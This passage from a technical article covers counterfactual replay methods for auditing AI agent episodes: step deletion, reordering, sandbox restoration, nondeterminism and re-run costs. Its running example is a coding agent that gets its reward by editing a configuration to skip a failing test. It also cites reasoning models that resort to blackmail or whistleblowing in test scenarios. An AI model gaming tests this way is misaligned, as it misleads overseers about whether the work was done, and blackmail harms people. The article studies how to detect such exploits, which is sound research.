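(The results for a model alone vary between rows because each row covers only tasks that were still running at the switch.)

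With the full history, the stronger model recovered less than half of its usual advantage. It did better without the weaker model's history, while the weaker model did worse without the stronger model's history. So if a strong model fails to rescue an episode, the files may be too damaged to fix, or the earlier text may have misled it. Running the switch both with and without the history helps to tell which. Neither version identifies a single decisive action, because switching models changes every later decision at once.

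### Fixed tail or live continuation?

An experimenter who edits an action must also choose how the episode continues. A fixed tail replays the remaining recorded actions, so it calls only the tools and the grader. A live continuation calls the agent's model at every remaining step and usually needs many repetitions.

Replaying the fixed tail and letting a live agent continue can give different results for almost any step. In the running example, without step 2, in which the agent read the tests, the fixed tail still earns the reward, but a live agent that has not read them may never make the configuration edit. Without step 5, in which the agent ran the tests, the fixed tail again earns the reward, because the grader runs the suite itself. A live agent would probably run the tests one step later.

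A fixed tail therefore gives no credit for gathering information, unless the command also changes something on the machine. Mathai and colleagues discard searches and file reads before they start, which makes sense for shortening a patch but wouldn't for the question-answering agent in *Bridge Evidence*, whose work is nearly all searching.

A recorded action may also stop working after the change, as with picking up the knife in the household task described earlier. *Prefix Executability* (2026) lists conditions an action must meet to count as executable. The tool must be available and its arguments valid, any values the action refers to must exist, the agent must have obtained the information it needs, the environment must be in a suitable state, and the environment must accept the action. A program checks these conditions in order and records the first action that fails.

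Suppose the agent in the running example had later improved a line it wrote in step 3. Without step 3, the command to replace that line would fail because the line would not exist. If the fixed tail then earned no reward, the experimenter could not tell from the reward alone whether the partial fix itself mattered or the missing line had broken a later edit. The experimenter can record the first failed action to see where to look, but one failure does not explain the lost reward by itself, since later actions may still work and the task may still succeed.

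An action that still executes but now does something different is harder to catch. A recorded mouse click lands on the same coordinates even if another button has moved there. *EchoPath* (2026), a system for reusing recorded screen actions, checks each action against the current screen and uses image matching to re-aim clicks. If the wrong application is open or a document is not in the required state, it treats the recording as unsafe to continue and can hand control back to the agent. This helps complete the task, but once the agent takes over, the tail of the replay no longer consists only of recorded actions.

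Live continuations avoid stale actions because the agent responds to its new situation, but the two branches soon stop resembling each other. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that chooses from a list of the actions available on a web page. They removed the agent's first choice from the list and ran it again. In 38% of cases, it responded with an action that the page did not offer. The new and original runs made the same choice in only 28.1% of pairs at the next step, and in 22.2% and 27.3% at the two steps after that. One step after the removal, the overlap between the words on the two runs' pages was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical vocabularies.

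Some of this disagreement might have occurred without the removal. The agent was using live websites, which can change between visits, and Aghzal and colleagues report no agreement rate for unedited re-runs alongside these figures. The figures therefore measure how much the branches differed, but not how much of that difference the removal caused. Whatever the cause, the seventh step of one branch may have nothing to do with the seventh step of the other, so it makes little sense to compare the branches step by step, though the experimenter can still compare their final rewards.

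### Changing the order

Reordering keeps all the actions and changes only when they happen. Suppose the experimenter swaps steps 4 and 5, so that the agent's test command runs before the configuration edit. The test fails, and the log records the failure. If the grader takes its result from that log, the reward falls to 0. If the grader instead runs the suite after submission, the edited configuration is already in place and the reward stays at 1.

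The swap can show when the edit has to happen, but deleting step 4 cannot, because that would give a reward of 0 with either grader. The swap works best with a fixed tail, because a live agent that saw the failure might rerun the tests after editing the configuration, replace the log and still earn the reward.

Many swaps are impossible because one action needs the result of another. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cloud computing. An agent creates a private network, a subnet, and a security group that controls which traffic to allow. It then adds a rule to the security group and starts a server. The network has to come first, the rule needs the security group, and the server needs both the subnet and the rule. The subnet can come before the security group, between the group and its rule, or after the rule, so only three of the 120 possible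 orders work.

In the coding example, step 4 depends on step 2 in a less obvious way. The configuration edit at step 4 uses the name of the failing test, which the agent learned at step 2. The recorded edit already contains the name, so the harness could execute it before step 2 without any error. But the agent could hardly have made the edit that early, since it did not yet know which test to skip. *Prefix Executability* excludes such cases by requiring that the agent already has the information it needs.

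A single transcript does not show which steps depend on each other, because each action appears in only one position. Li, Cheng and colleagues infer the dependencies from many successful transcripts of the same task. If one agent creates the subnet before the security group and another does the reverse, neither action depends on the other. The method works well only when the order of steps varies enough between transcripts. On their cloud tasks, the inferred dependencies had an F1 score of at most 0.41 (1 is perfect) when the transcripts showed 80% or fewer of the independent pairs in both orders. At 90%, the score rose to 0.87. An experimenter with only a few transcripts is probably better off swapping two steps in a sandbox to see whether the swap fails.

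Few published experiments, if any, appear to swap actions an agent has executed and compare the resulting rewards. Li, Cheng and colleagues use the dependencies they infer to run tasks more efficiently, not to measure whether order affects reward. Other work reorders what the agent reads. *The Default Trap* (2026) describes a test that shows customer-service agents a list of a customer's orders or reservations in either its original or reversed order, without changing the underlying records. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rearranged the records of past actions and their scores that an agent consults before deciding. Moving each action together with its score did not change the agent's decisions, but swapping scores between actions did. When the agent's memory was limited, the order in which it received the records also mattered. These experiments test how an agent uses information,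 and would not reveal a grader that reads a log too early.

### Alternatives the agent would not choose

An experimenter can force an action that the agent would never take, but the agent may not treat it as its own. Macar and colleagues tested this with reasoning models in scenarios where they sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or context. For the rest, they sampled from the model at the point of insertion and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

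The sentences from elsewhere mostly had effects near zero, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the text just after a handwritten sentence showed no reaction to it 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for a sentence the model had produced in place. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubt makes no difference.

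This warning applies only partly to an agent's actions, because a command changes the machine whether or not the agent would have chosen it, whereas a model can ignore a sentence in its reasoning. An unnatural replacement for the configuration edit still leaves the failing test active, so a fixed-tail replay remains informative. In a live continuation, however, the measured effect includes the agent's reaction to the strange action. It therefore helps to sample the policy several times at the chosen step and report how often the alternative comes up. Forcing an alternative that never comes up can still be the right choice for exposing a habitual exploit, as long as the result is not presented as the agent's normal behaviour.

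Some steps have no meaningful alternative. If the agent never submits, the grader may have nothing to grade, so step 6 appears to earn the entire reward. The same is true of creating the network in the cloud example. Any successful agent would take both steps, so their large effects don't help explain how this particular episode succeeded.

Editing an agent's history can create situations that are impossible, not just unlikely. If the experimenter erases the configuration edit from the agent's memory but leaves it on the machine, the agent may list the changed files, find one it does not remember touching, and restore the original. The reward then disappears only because the agent's memory contradicted the machine. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest changing the history and the machine together, as an alternative to going back to before the edit. Even without a contradiction, missing history changes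 how an agent works. In the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, episodes that the stronger GPT model took over averaged 17 steps with the earlier history and 25 without it, perhaps because without it the model had to rediscover what the weaker one had already found.

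## Can an episode be restored exactly when the environment or the model is not deterministic?

Every edit described so far assumes that the experimenter can return to the moment before the changed step. An exact return is possible with a sealed sandbox and a model running on the experimenter's own hardware, but the experimenter can easily get it wrong without noticing. It is usually impossible with a hosted model or a live website. However, a step effect is an average, so estimating it only requires re-runs that behave like the original situation on average.

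### What has to be restored

| Part of the situation | Example in a coding episode | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The partial fix, installed packages | Later edits fail or change the wrong text |
| Running processes | A database server, an open Python session | Commands fail because the server or a variable is gone |
| Clock | A login that lasts an hour | The login has expired by the time of the re-run |
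| Random streams | Random test order, simulated tool failures | Different calls fail |
| Network services | A package index, a remote database | The service has changed, or still contains the agent's earlier changes |
| The agent's context | Instructions, earlier actions and observations | The agent chooses with different information |
| The model's internal cache | Intermediate results for text already processed | The probabilities of the next words shift slightly |

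Files and processes have to be restored to the same point in the episode. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, a running process still has in memory the contents of files that no longer exist. A process restored without its files works on files that have changed since that point.

Restoring an episode can require state from before it began. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tests whether phone agents can recover from 80 recorded errors. Repeating the recorded actions led back to the error in 65 cases but not in the other 15, mainly because of state left by earlier tasks. For example, some screens list apps by most recent use, so the same tap can land on a different app. The researchers rebuilt those 15 states by hand and saved them as snapshots of the whole virtual phone.

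An incomplete restoration can also expose information from after the restored point. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an agent go back to an earlier point after a mistake. The tool restores the working files but not the version history of a repository at the top level of the workspace, so commits the agent made after the restored point stay in the history, where the agent could find them. This affected only 2 of the paper's 82 benchmark tasks, but in a counterfactual replay those commits could give the re-run agent the solution it is supposed to work out again.

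### Three ways back to an earlier step

The simplest method is to re-execute the recorded actions from the beginning. It needs no special software, and in a deterministic environment the experimenter can check every observation against the recording, as ReplayRCA does byte for byte. *Trace2Eval* (2026) makes a similar comparison for each call to measure how well it has rebuilt an environment that nobody saved.

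Re-execution is slow, however, and some actions are not safe to repeat. *Belayer* (2026) warns that repeating an action from an uncertain state can duplicate its effects, such as by adding the same line to a file twice. Re-execution also has to be verified by checking the resulting state, not just the code. Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss an experiment in which Min and colleagues rebuilt 590 points by re-executing code and confirmed each one with a hash of the code (a short fingerprint of data). The hash would have matched even if the same code had led to a different state.

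A snapshot saves the state itself. Dong and colleagues compared several methods on agents that search for bug fixes by repeatedly backtracking, and measured these average times:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and re-execute its actions | 0.31 s, once per episode | 14.2 s |
| E2B, a snapshot of the whole virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
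| CubeSandbox, a snapshot of the whole virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. Between steps, an average of 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data changed. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer that contains recent changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. To save the process, it makes a suspended copy that shares memory with the original until one of them writes to it. It does this while the agent waits for the model's next response, so saving adds no delay. It does not save the virtual machine's operating-system kernel or files outside the task's repository.

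The remaining method reuses recorded results instead of producing them again. When AgentRewind goes back to a step, it returns the recorded model responses and tool results up to that step without calling the model or the tools, and restores the files from a saved version. It then calls the model, and everything from that call on runs live. The replay therefore doesn't repeat emails or purchases from the earlier steps, but any server or Python session those steps started is also missing unless something else restores it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) instead feeds recorded responses to the original multi-agent program as it runs again, so that the program rebuilds its own internal state.

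These methods work well together. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a system for training office agents, allows either snapshots or re-execution, and rejects a restored state if its fingerprints or the grader's requirements don't match.

### Identical snapshots that replay differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots with matching hashes replay the same way. Their environment, AgentCE-Bench, has tools that can fail at random. They took snapshots at 24 points across six kinds of task and replaced the agent with a fixed program that already had the right answers and retried failed calls. With no model involved, any difference between replays had to come from the environment or the restoration.

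With random failures switched off, restored copies passed the hash check at all 108 distinct states, and the check caught all 45 small changes that the researchers made on purpose. But the hash covers only what the snapshot contains, so the check cannot detect anything the snapshot leaves out.

The researchers then turned on random failures and restored five copies of each snapshot, giving each copy's process the same seed (the number that determines a random stream). The copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. But they differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed, and at 20 when 20% failed.

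The snapshot did not record how far the live run had advanced through its random stream. Suppose a tool call fails when the next random number is below 0.20, and the stream is 0.71, 0.15, 0.48, 0.90, 0.33, 0.08. The live run has used three numbers by the time of the snapshot, so its next three calls get 0.90, 0.33 and 0.08, and the third of these calls fails. A copy restored in a newly seeded process starts again at 0.71, so its second call fails instead. Every other copy does the same, so the copies match one another but all differ from the live run.

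The researchers calculated that two unrelated random sequences would differ at about 45% and 84% of the points. The restored copies differed from the live run at 38% and 83%, so they were hardly closer to it than a run with an unrelated random sequence would be.

Saving the position in the random number stream and restoring it before each continuation removed every disagreement with the live run. Re-executing the recorded actions from the start with the same seed also worked at all 24 points, because it drew the same random numbers. These results show only that any other missing state did not affect this program.

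The final scores were the same in every condition, even without the fix. The program kept retrying until a call succeeded, so which calls failed did not affect the result. If Pakhomov and Nijkamp had compared only scores, they would have concluded that the restoration was perfect. A real agent might change its plan after a failed call, and they did not measure how often that would change the reward.

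### How much has to match?

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the answer to "did it replay?" depends on what is compared. They took 71 failed episodes from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps, and re-executed the recorded code twice under each of two settings. One used the declared settings, including a fixed seed. The other also reset the random-number generator before every recorded interaction. These are the numbers of episodes that matched the original:

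| What had to match | Declared settings | Random numbers reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and grader's verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and grader's verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Grader's verdict only | 70 | 70 |

(The verdict includes the numbers of tests passed and failed. One episode never finished within the time limit.)

Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were harmless to the recorded code. In 25 episodes, the replay printed a login token with a different expiry time, and 24 of these still ended with the right database changes and verdict. In another four, the output and verdict matched but the database did not, partly because its password-reset codes were different. A live agent is harder to predict because it might react to a change in the printed text that the recorded code ignores.

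One episode passed every check under both settings, but the replay under the declared settings differed from the original episode in a way that changed the result of a new action. The agent had logged in 20 times. Under the declared settings, each login produced a different token. Resetting the random numbers made all 20 tokens identical, which agrees with the original episode's log. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to change a playlist using the first one. The change succeeded under the declared settings but failed after the resets, because logging out had cancelled the only token.

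Some restorations fail without any error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld by copying its database files back, the program kept using the databases it already had in memory. Similarly, Liu and Lu found that running AppWorld's grader can redirect the program to different databases, so a comparison made after grading would have wrongly rejected ten of the 68 matching episodes.

### Why the same text does not recreate the model's state

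Language models also introduce variation, even when the experimenter fixes the seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A model server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason hosted models give varying results, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). Some models also send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the text after that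 token may then differ too.

Feeding text back to a model causes the same problem. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It computes these results one token at a time, but when it receives the same text as a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. As a result, the cache and the next-token probabilities are slightly different.

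In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Nils Matteson measured how much this affects credit for individual tokens. The models solved school mathematics problems, and Matteson chose tokens where the model's two most likely options had been close. The credit for a token was the share of correct answers when the model continued from it, minus the share when it continued from the runner-up. Matteson estimated each credit three times, with the same random seeds:

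1. The model continued from the original cache, which was still in memory.
2. The model did exactly the same again.
3. Matteson cleared the cache, and the model recomputed it from the text.

The disagreement between the first two passes is the replica floor, the amount by which two nominally identical measurements differ. Two estimates disagree here if one is positive and the other is zero or negative, or the reverse, and likewise for zero and negative. The percentages cover tokens with a credit other than zero in at least one pass:

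| Model and number of continuations per option | Replica floor | Disagreement after re-feeding the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 at temperature 0 | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with GRPO, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4, with batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% |

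Re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement to a floor of 9% to 23%. It added 7 to 21 points in a stricter count that included only tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass. Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Credit switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases.

Batch-invariant kernels are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. With them, all three passes gave identical results for all 395 tokens tested (last row of the table), so the disagreement came from the arithmetic and not from a mistake in the experiment.

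Re-feeding seems to have little effect on credit averaged over many tokens. In the main setting, it changed the average by −0.011, with an interval from −0.029 to +0.006. But it does change which tokens are identified as critical. Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction and measured the overlap between selections as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. In the main setting, the overlap was 0.84 between the two identical passes and 0.68 after re-feeding. For Phi-4-mini, it was 0.63 and 0.34. With four continuations per option, one changed answer moves the credit by 0.25, often enough to move a token across the cutoff.

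The experiment used one set of problems, one inference engine and one type of processor, and looked only at close decisions. It also included only one re-feeding pass, so we don't know how well re-fed runs agree with each other. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's internal state, one possible remedy, but recommends batch-invariant kernels first.

When measuring the effects of an agent's steps, the original-action control removes much of the problem. The model re-reads the history as text in both branches, so neither has the advantage of the original cache. Choosing the single most important step of an episode is riskier, because it resembles choosing critical tokens. If steps are ranked from only a handful of re-runs, a different step may come first the next time. The usual way to reduce this noise is to average over more re-runs.

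### Can the model be made deterministic?

An experimenter who runs the model can largely remove this source of variation. The inference engines vLLM and SGLang offer batch-invariant kernels, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the original version from Thinking Machines Lab gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs with about 61.5% overhead, and that SGLang's developers later cut the overhead to about 34%.

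The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels depends on how the server applies them. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism slowed down its whole batch, and tokens per second fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast, nondeterministic way, checks it, and redoes only the parts that fail the check. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software, so a replay on another type of processor may still differ.

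Users of hosted models don't have this choice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and all four outputs they could compare differed from the originals. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced their original outputs. Four outputs are a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, which a user cannot check.

### When is an exact replay necessary?

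Only an exact replay can show whether *this* episode would have earned its reward without the configuration edit, with the same luck throughout. If the restored sandbox starts at the wrong point in a random stream, the comparison mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of different tool failures. Exactness also helps fixed-tail replay. If replaying the tail unchanged reliably reproduces the original observations and reward, one run without the configuration edit can be enough to show that the recorded path needed it.

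To estimate a step's effect, the restored runs need the same probabilities of success as runs from the original situation, but not the same random draws. Copying the random stream exactly can make the estimate worse. Five copies with the same stream position all get the same tool failures if they make the same calls, so they give less information about the average than five copies with different random draws. The experimenter should give each pair of runs a new seed, but can use the same seed for both runs in a pair to reduce noise.

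Showing that two distributions are equal is harder than showing that two runs are identical, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checking that the measured difference and its uncertainty fall within that margin. After the fix, they found no disagreements at 24 points. If those points had been a random sample, which they were not, this result would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14%.

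### Live websites, other people and irreversible actions

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere. Some outside actions, such as downloading a package, are harmless to repeat, but others, such as writing to a remote database, need help from the outside service. According to Dong and colleagues, the service can support reversible transactions, hold back the output until later, or carry out a second action that compensates for the first. *Belayer* avoids the problem by preventing agents from changing outside systems.

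Live websites may have changed by the time of the replay, and saved pages help only until the agent takes an action that wasn't in the original episode. A working copy of the site can respond to new actions, but the result then applies to the copy and may not hold for the live site.

People are even harder to restore to an earlier state. A customer who has already answered the agent's question can't answer it again as if for the first time, and nobody knows what they would have said to a different question. An experimenter can reset a simulated customer before each replay, but the replays then measure how the agent does with simulated customers rather than real ones. An experimenter can also replace a real payment service with a fake one before the episode begins, but once an agent has sent real money, no replay can show what the recipient would have done without it.

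### What a study should report

Chenchen Zhang asks researchers to distinguish between re-feeding text, resuming the model's original state and restoring the environment, since none of these implies the others. Together with the experiments above, this suggests that a replay study should report:

- what it restored and by which method, and which parts of the situation it left out;
- how often an unedited re-run matched the original episode or a separate re-execution of it, and not only other restored copies;
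- what had to match (printed output, database contents, reward), and whether the comparison took place before the grader ran;
- the replica floor, from two sets of re-runs with nothing changed between them;
- which random streams it saved, and which runs used the same seeds;
- where the model ran, on what hardware and software, and whether the kernels were batch-invariant;
- how many episodes it dropped because they could not be restored, and what kind they were.

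Dropping episodes can distort the results because long and complicated episodes are the hardest to restore. In Liu and Lu's experiment, the strictest check under the declared settings would have kept all 41 episodes with at most one login. It would have kept only 4 of the 24 episodes with at least 20 interactions, and none of the 20 that used more than one app.

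## How many re-runs are needed, and what do they cost?

Even when restored runs behave like the original situation on average, a step effect estimated from a few of them can be badly wrong by chance. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise gets 0. One re-run then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k re-runs has variance p(1 − p)/k. The step effect compares two such averages, one for each arm of the experiment (original action and reference action). If both arms succeed at about the same rate, the variance of the difference is twice as large. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

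**standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/k)**

When p is near one half, this is about √(0.5/k). The table applies this approximation to a 60-step episode. Testing every step takes 2 × 60 × k continuations, each covering about half of the episode on average because it starts at the tested step.

| Re-runs per arm (k) | Standard error | 95% interval | Continuations for 60 steps | Equivalent in full episodes |
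|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | ±0.62 | 600 | 300 |
| 16 | 0.18 | ±0.35 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 0.05 | ±0.10 | 24,000 | 12,000 |

An experimenter needs about 100 re-runs per arm to detect a true effect of 0.2 four times out of five. An effect of 0.1 takes about 400 per arm, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed.

The standard error is largest when success rates are near one half. In the running example, the agent earned the reward in 15 of 16 runs with the configuration edit and 4 of 16 without it. The estimated effect has a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.93. An exploit that makes the reward nearly certain therefore takes relatively few re-runs to detect, provided the agent seldom earns the reward without it.

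The standard error formula fails when every run has the same result, because it gives zero. Three failures in a row are weak evidence that success is impossible, because an agent that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail all three runs in 5% of cases. By the same 5% threshold, 16 straight failures only rule out success rates above 17%.

Searching 60 steps for the most important one causes another problem. Even if no step had any effect, the largest of 60 estimates would be about 0.4 on average with 16 re-runs per arm. The experimenter should therefore run the winning step again and use only the new runs to estimate its effect. (Testing every combination of steps is out of the question, since 60 steps have more than a billion billion subsets.)

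### An audit with 27,520 re-runs

In the October 2026 revision of the ALFWorld audit, Haiyue Zhang measured how well replay results repeat. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 episodes, 172 in all, and at each step ran the agent's own action and four alternatives sampled from the same model. Each action got two banks of 16 re-runs, with new random seeds for the second bank. That makes 172 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 re-runs.

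The two banks differ only by chance, so a reliable measurement should give similar step effects in both. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.736, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the steps, was 0.330. A few large effects that appear in both banks can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the order of the small ones is mostly noise. Among pairs of steps from the same episode with no tie in either bank, the same step had the higher effect in both banks for 103 of 150 pairs (69%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

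More re-runs improved the estimated sizes of the actions' effects much more than their order. When Zhang compared one re-run per action from the first bank with the full second bank, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were both 0.236. Using 16 re-runs per action tripled the Pearson correlation but raised the Spearman correlation by less than 0.1.

Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second bank were clearly different from zero, as was 1 effect in the first bank. The typical interval in the second bank was 0.59 wide. Zhang's intervals are conservative because they combine five intervals that must all hold at once, so another method might have found a few more effects. The other 169 steps may well have had effects that 16 re-runs per action could not detect.

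For the test on 30 failed episodes described earlier, Zhang also used the two banks, picking each replacement action by its results in the first and measuring its success in the second. At the least confident step, the replacement succeeded in 10.2% of runs and the agent's own action in 1.7%, a gain of 8.54 percentage points. However, replacements picked the same way at a random step succeeded in 6.9% of runs. Choosing the low-confidence step added only 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so it may not have helped.

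In a later analysis, Zhang split the 8.54 points into three parts:

- 3.75 points were the average gain from replacing an action at any of the four steps.
- 2.45 points arose because the agent's own action did worse at the chosen steps than at the others.
- 2.34 points came from better results with the replacement at the chosen steps than at the average step.

So most of the gain does not show that low confidence identifies the right step.

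Zhang also revised a claim about language-model judges. According to the August abstract, none of the usual ways of scoring steps, including asking a judge, identified the steps that mattered better than chance. The October revision reports a modest correlation between the judge's scores and the original replay measurements, with a median of 0.11 within episodes (p = 0.002 after correction). With the deeper re-runs, the median was 0.775, but Zhang could calculate the correlation for only 13 of the 43 episodes, and the interval for the median ran from 0 to 0.775. These results don't support the August claim about judges, but they also don't show that judges are reliable.

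The two banks took 28 hours on one A100 processor and produced 82 million tokens, about 3,000 per continuation. They took little compute because the model is small and the household is simulated in text. At 100,000 to 500,000 tokens per coding episode, the 960 full-episode equivalents in the table above would total 96 million to 480 million tokens for a single episode, though these figures probably include text the agent reads but doesn't write.

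### Choosing which steps to test

Fixed-tail replay is a good first pass because it needs no model calls and, where it is reliable, only one run per deleted action, so 60 steps take 60 runs of the tools and the grader. The experimenter can then run live continuations only for the actions whose deletion changed the reward. In the six-step example, setting aside the submission, only the configuration edit remains, so the experimenter needs 32 continuations instead of 192.

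This first pass misses steps that only gathered information. It also misses an action if another action in the episode would have earned the reward anyway.

Another option is to test only the steps where the agent was uncertain, because resampling reveals little about steps where it nearly always does the same thing. Such steps are common. In the original version of the audit, Zhang could not get four different alternatives in 300 draws at 13.1% of steps for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

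Skipping these steps saves a lot of computation, but it would also miss an exploit that the agent uses habitually. Screening by type of action is probably safer when looking for exploits. The experimenter can start with actions that change files or run commands.

### Searching by halves

If the reference is a fresh draw from the agent's own policy, neighbouring steps can share re-runs. Continuations that start just after step 10 are both the original-action control for step 10 and the reference runs for step 11, because the agent chooses step 11 afresh. Testing 60 steps with 16 re-runs at each point then takes 960 continuations instead of 1,920.

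Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, save more by not testing every point. They studied failed attempts at SWE-bench tasks and wanted to find where the agent's chance of success fell. Their search works like this:

1. Run 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Take up to three pairs of neighbouring points whose success rates differ by at least 0.25, starting with the largest difference. Test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the drop, and repeat until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
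3. Raise the number of re-runs at both ends of the largest drop to 32.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of re-runs that start just after step 20, but in only 10% of those that start just after step 25. If the rate is still 60% after step 22 but 10% after step 23, then step 23 caused the drop, and finding it took two extra starting points. For a gap of 32 steps, repeatedly halving the gap takes 5 extra starting points, while testing every step in between takes 31.

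The full procedure took an average of 331 continuations per failed episode, including runs to confirm when the episode could no longer be rescued and to check steps that language-model judges had blamed. Before the search began, Shen and colleagues also ran 150 tasks eight times each and found only 21 on which the agent succeeded between two and six times. On most of the others it always succeeded or always failed, so finding where its chances changed would have revealed little.

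Halving depends on accurate early estimates, and estimates from eight re-runs are often wrong. If the true success rate is one half at two neighbouring points, the estimates will still show a drop of at least 0.25 about 23% of the time, and the search may then follow a drop that doesn't exist. Both ends of the largest drop reached 32 re-runs in only 13 of the 47 episodes. In the rest, the drop under test shrank as the runs accumulated, and the largest drop was then one that had not received the extra runs.

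The search also finds little when the agent's chance of success declines gradually. A loss of 0.6 spread evenly over 30 steps is 0.02 per step, and detecting an effect that small 80% of the time would take about 9,800 re-runs per arm.

The halving search can miss a fall in the success rate followed by a recovery, because it compares only the two ends of a stretch. In a rewarded episode, an honest mistake might ruin the agent's chances and an exploit three steps later might restore them. If both happen between the same two tested points, the success rates at those points match and the search skips the stretch containing the exploit. Shen and colleagues found clear recoveries on two of their curves, but they studied failures, and recoveries are likely to be more common in episodes that ended in reward.

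Li, Lee and colleagues use a more general version of the same idea in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*. They studied game-playing agents that do well in a simulator but badly in a disturbed copy of the game. To find the disturbances responsible, their method divides the episode into blocks and measures how much of the lost score comes back when one or more blocks follow the undisturbed simulator instead. It discards blocks that make little difference, splits the rest and repeats. The number of runs grows roughly as 2^K × log T, where T is the number of steps and K is the number that matter. An episode of 1,750 steps takes 11 rounds of halving.

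In the video game Pong, where blackouts hid the screen at random moments, this method needed 28 runs for a 100-step episode and 156 for a 3,000-step episode. Estimating each step's contribution separately took 750 runs for 100 steps and 4,200 for 300. For episodes of 500 steps or more, it usually did not succeed within the 5,000-run limit.

The method saves this many runs only when few steps matter, each has a sizeable effect, they interact little, and their effects point in the same direction. If two steps in the same block have opposite effects, they can cancel out, and the method then discards both. Li and colleagues also used fairly predictable games and planted the disturbances themselves. A language-model agent behaves differently on each run, so every test of a block would need repeating. With 16 runs per test, the 28 runs for Pong would become 448.

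### Making each re-run cheaper

The table counts a continuation as half an episode because snapshots avoid repeating the steps before the tested one. Half is too low for language-model agents, because the model receives the whole history again at every step, so late steps take more compute than early ones. If the compute for a step is proportional to the length of the history, the average continuation takes two thirds as much compute as a full episode, and the 1,920 continuations take as much as 1,280 episodes.

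Model servers reduce this cost by reusing the KV cache when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, as all re-runs from one point do. Cached text still costs money, though, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 59.5% of agents' estimated total cost to it.

AgentRewind reuses recorded responses to avoid model calls before the tested step. The software described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) can also reuse recorded responses after that step. When someone forks an episode, it returns the recorded response to any unchanged request and calls the model only for new requests.

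For a live original-action control, however, the experimenter has to switch this cache off after the tested step. Otherwise, because the control makes the same requests as the recorded episode, the cache would return the recorded responses. Sixteen control runs would then all repeat the original episode, and the experimenter might mistake their perfect agreement for a precise measurement.

Grading can also take a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues graded identical patches only once. They re-graded a random 10% to check that the tests gave stable results, and found no disagreements in 46 re-evaluations.

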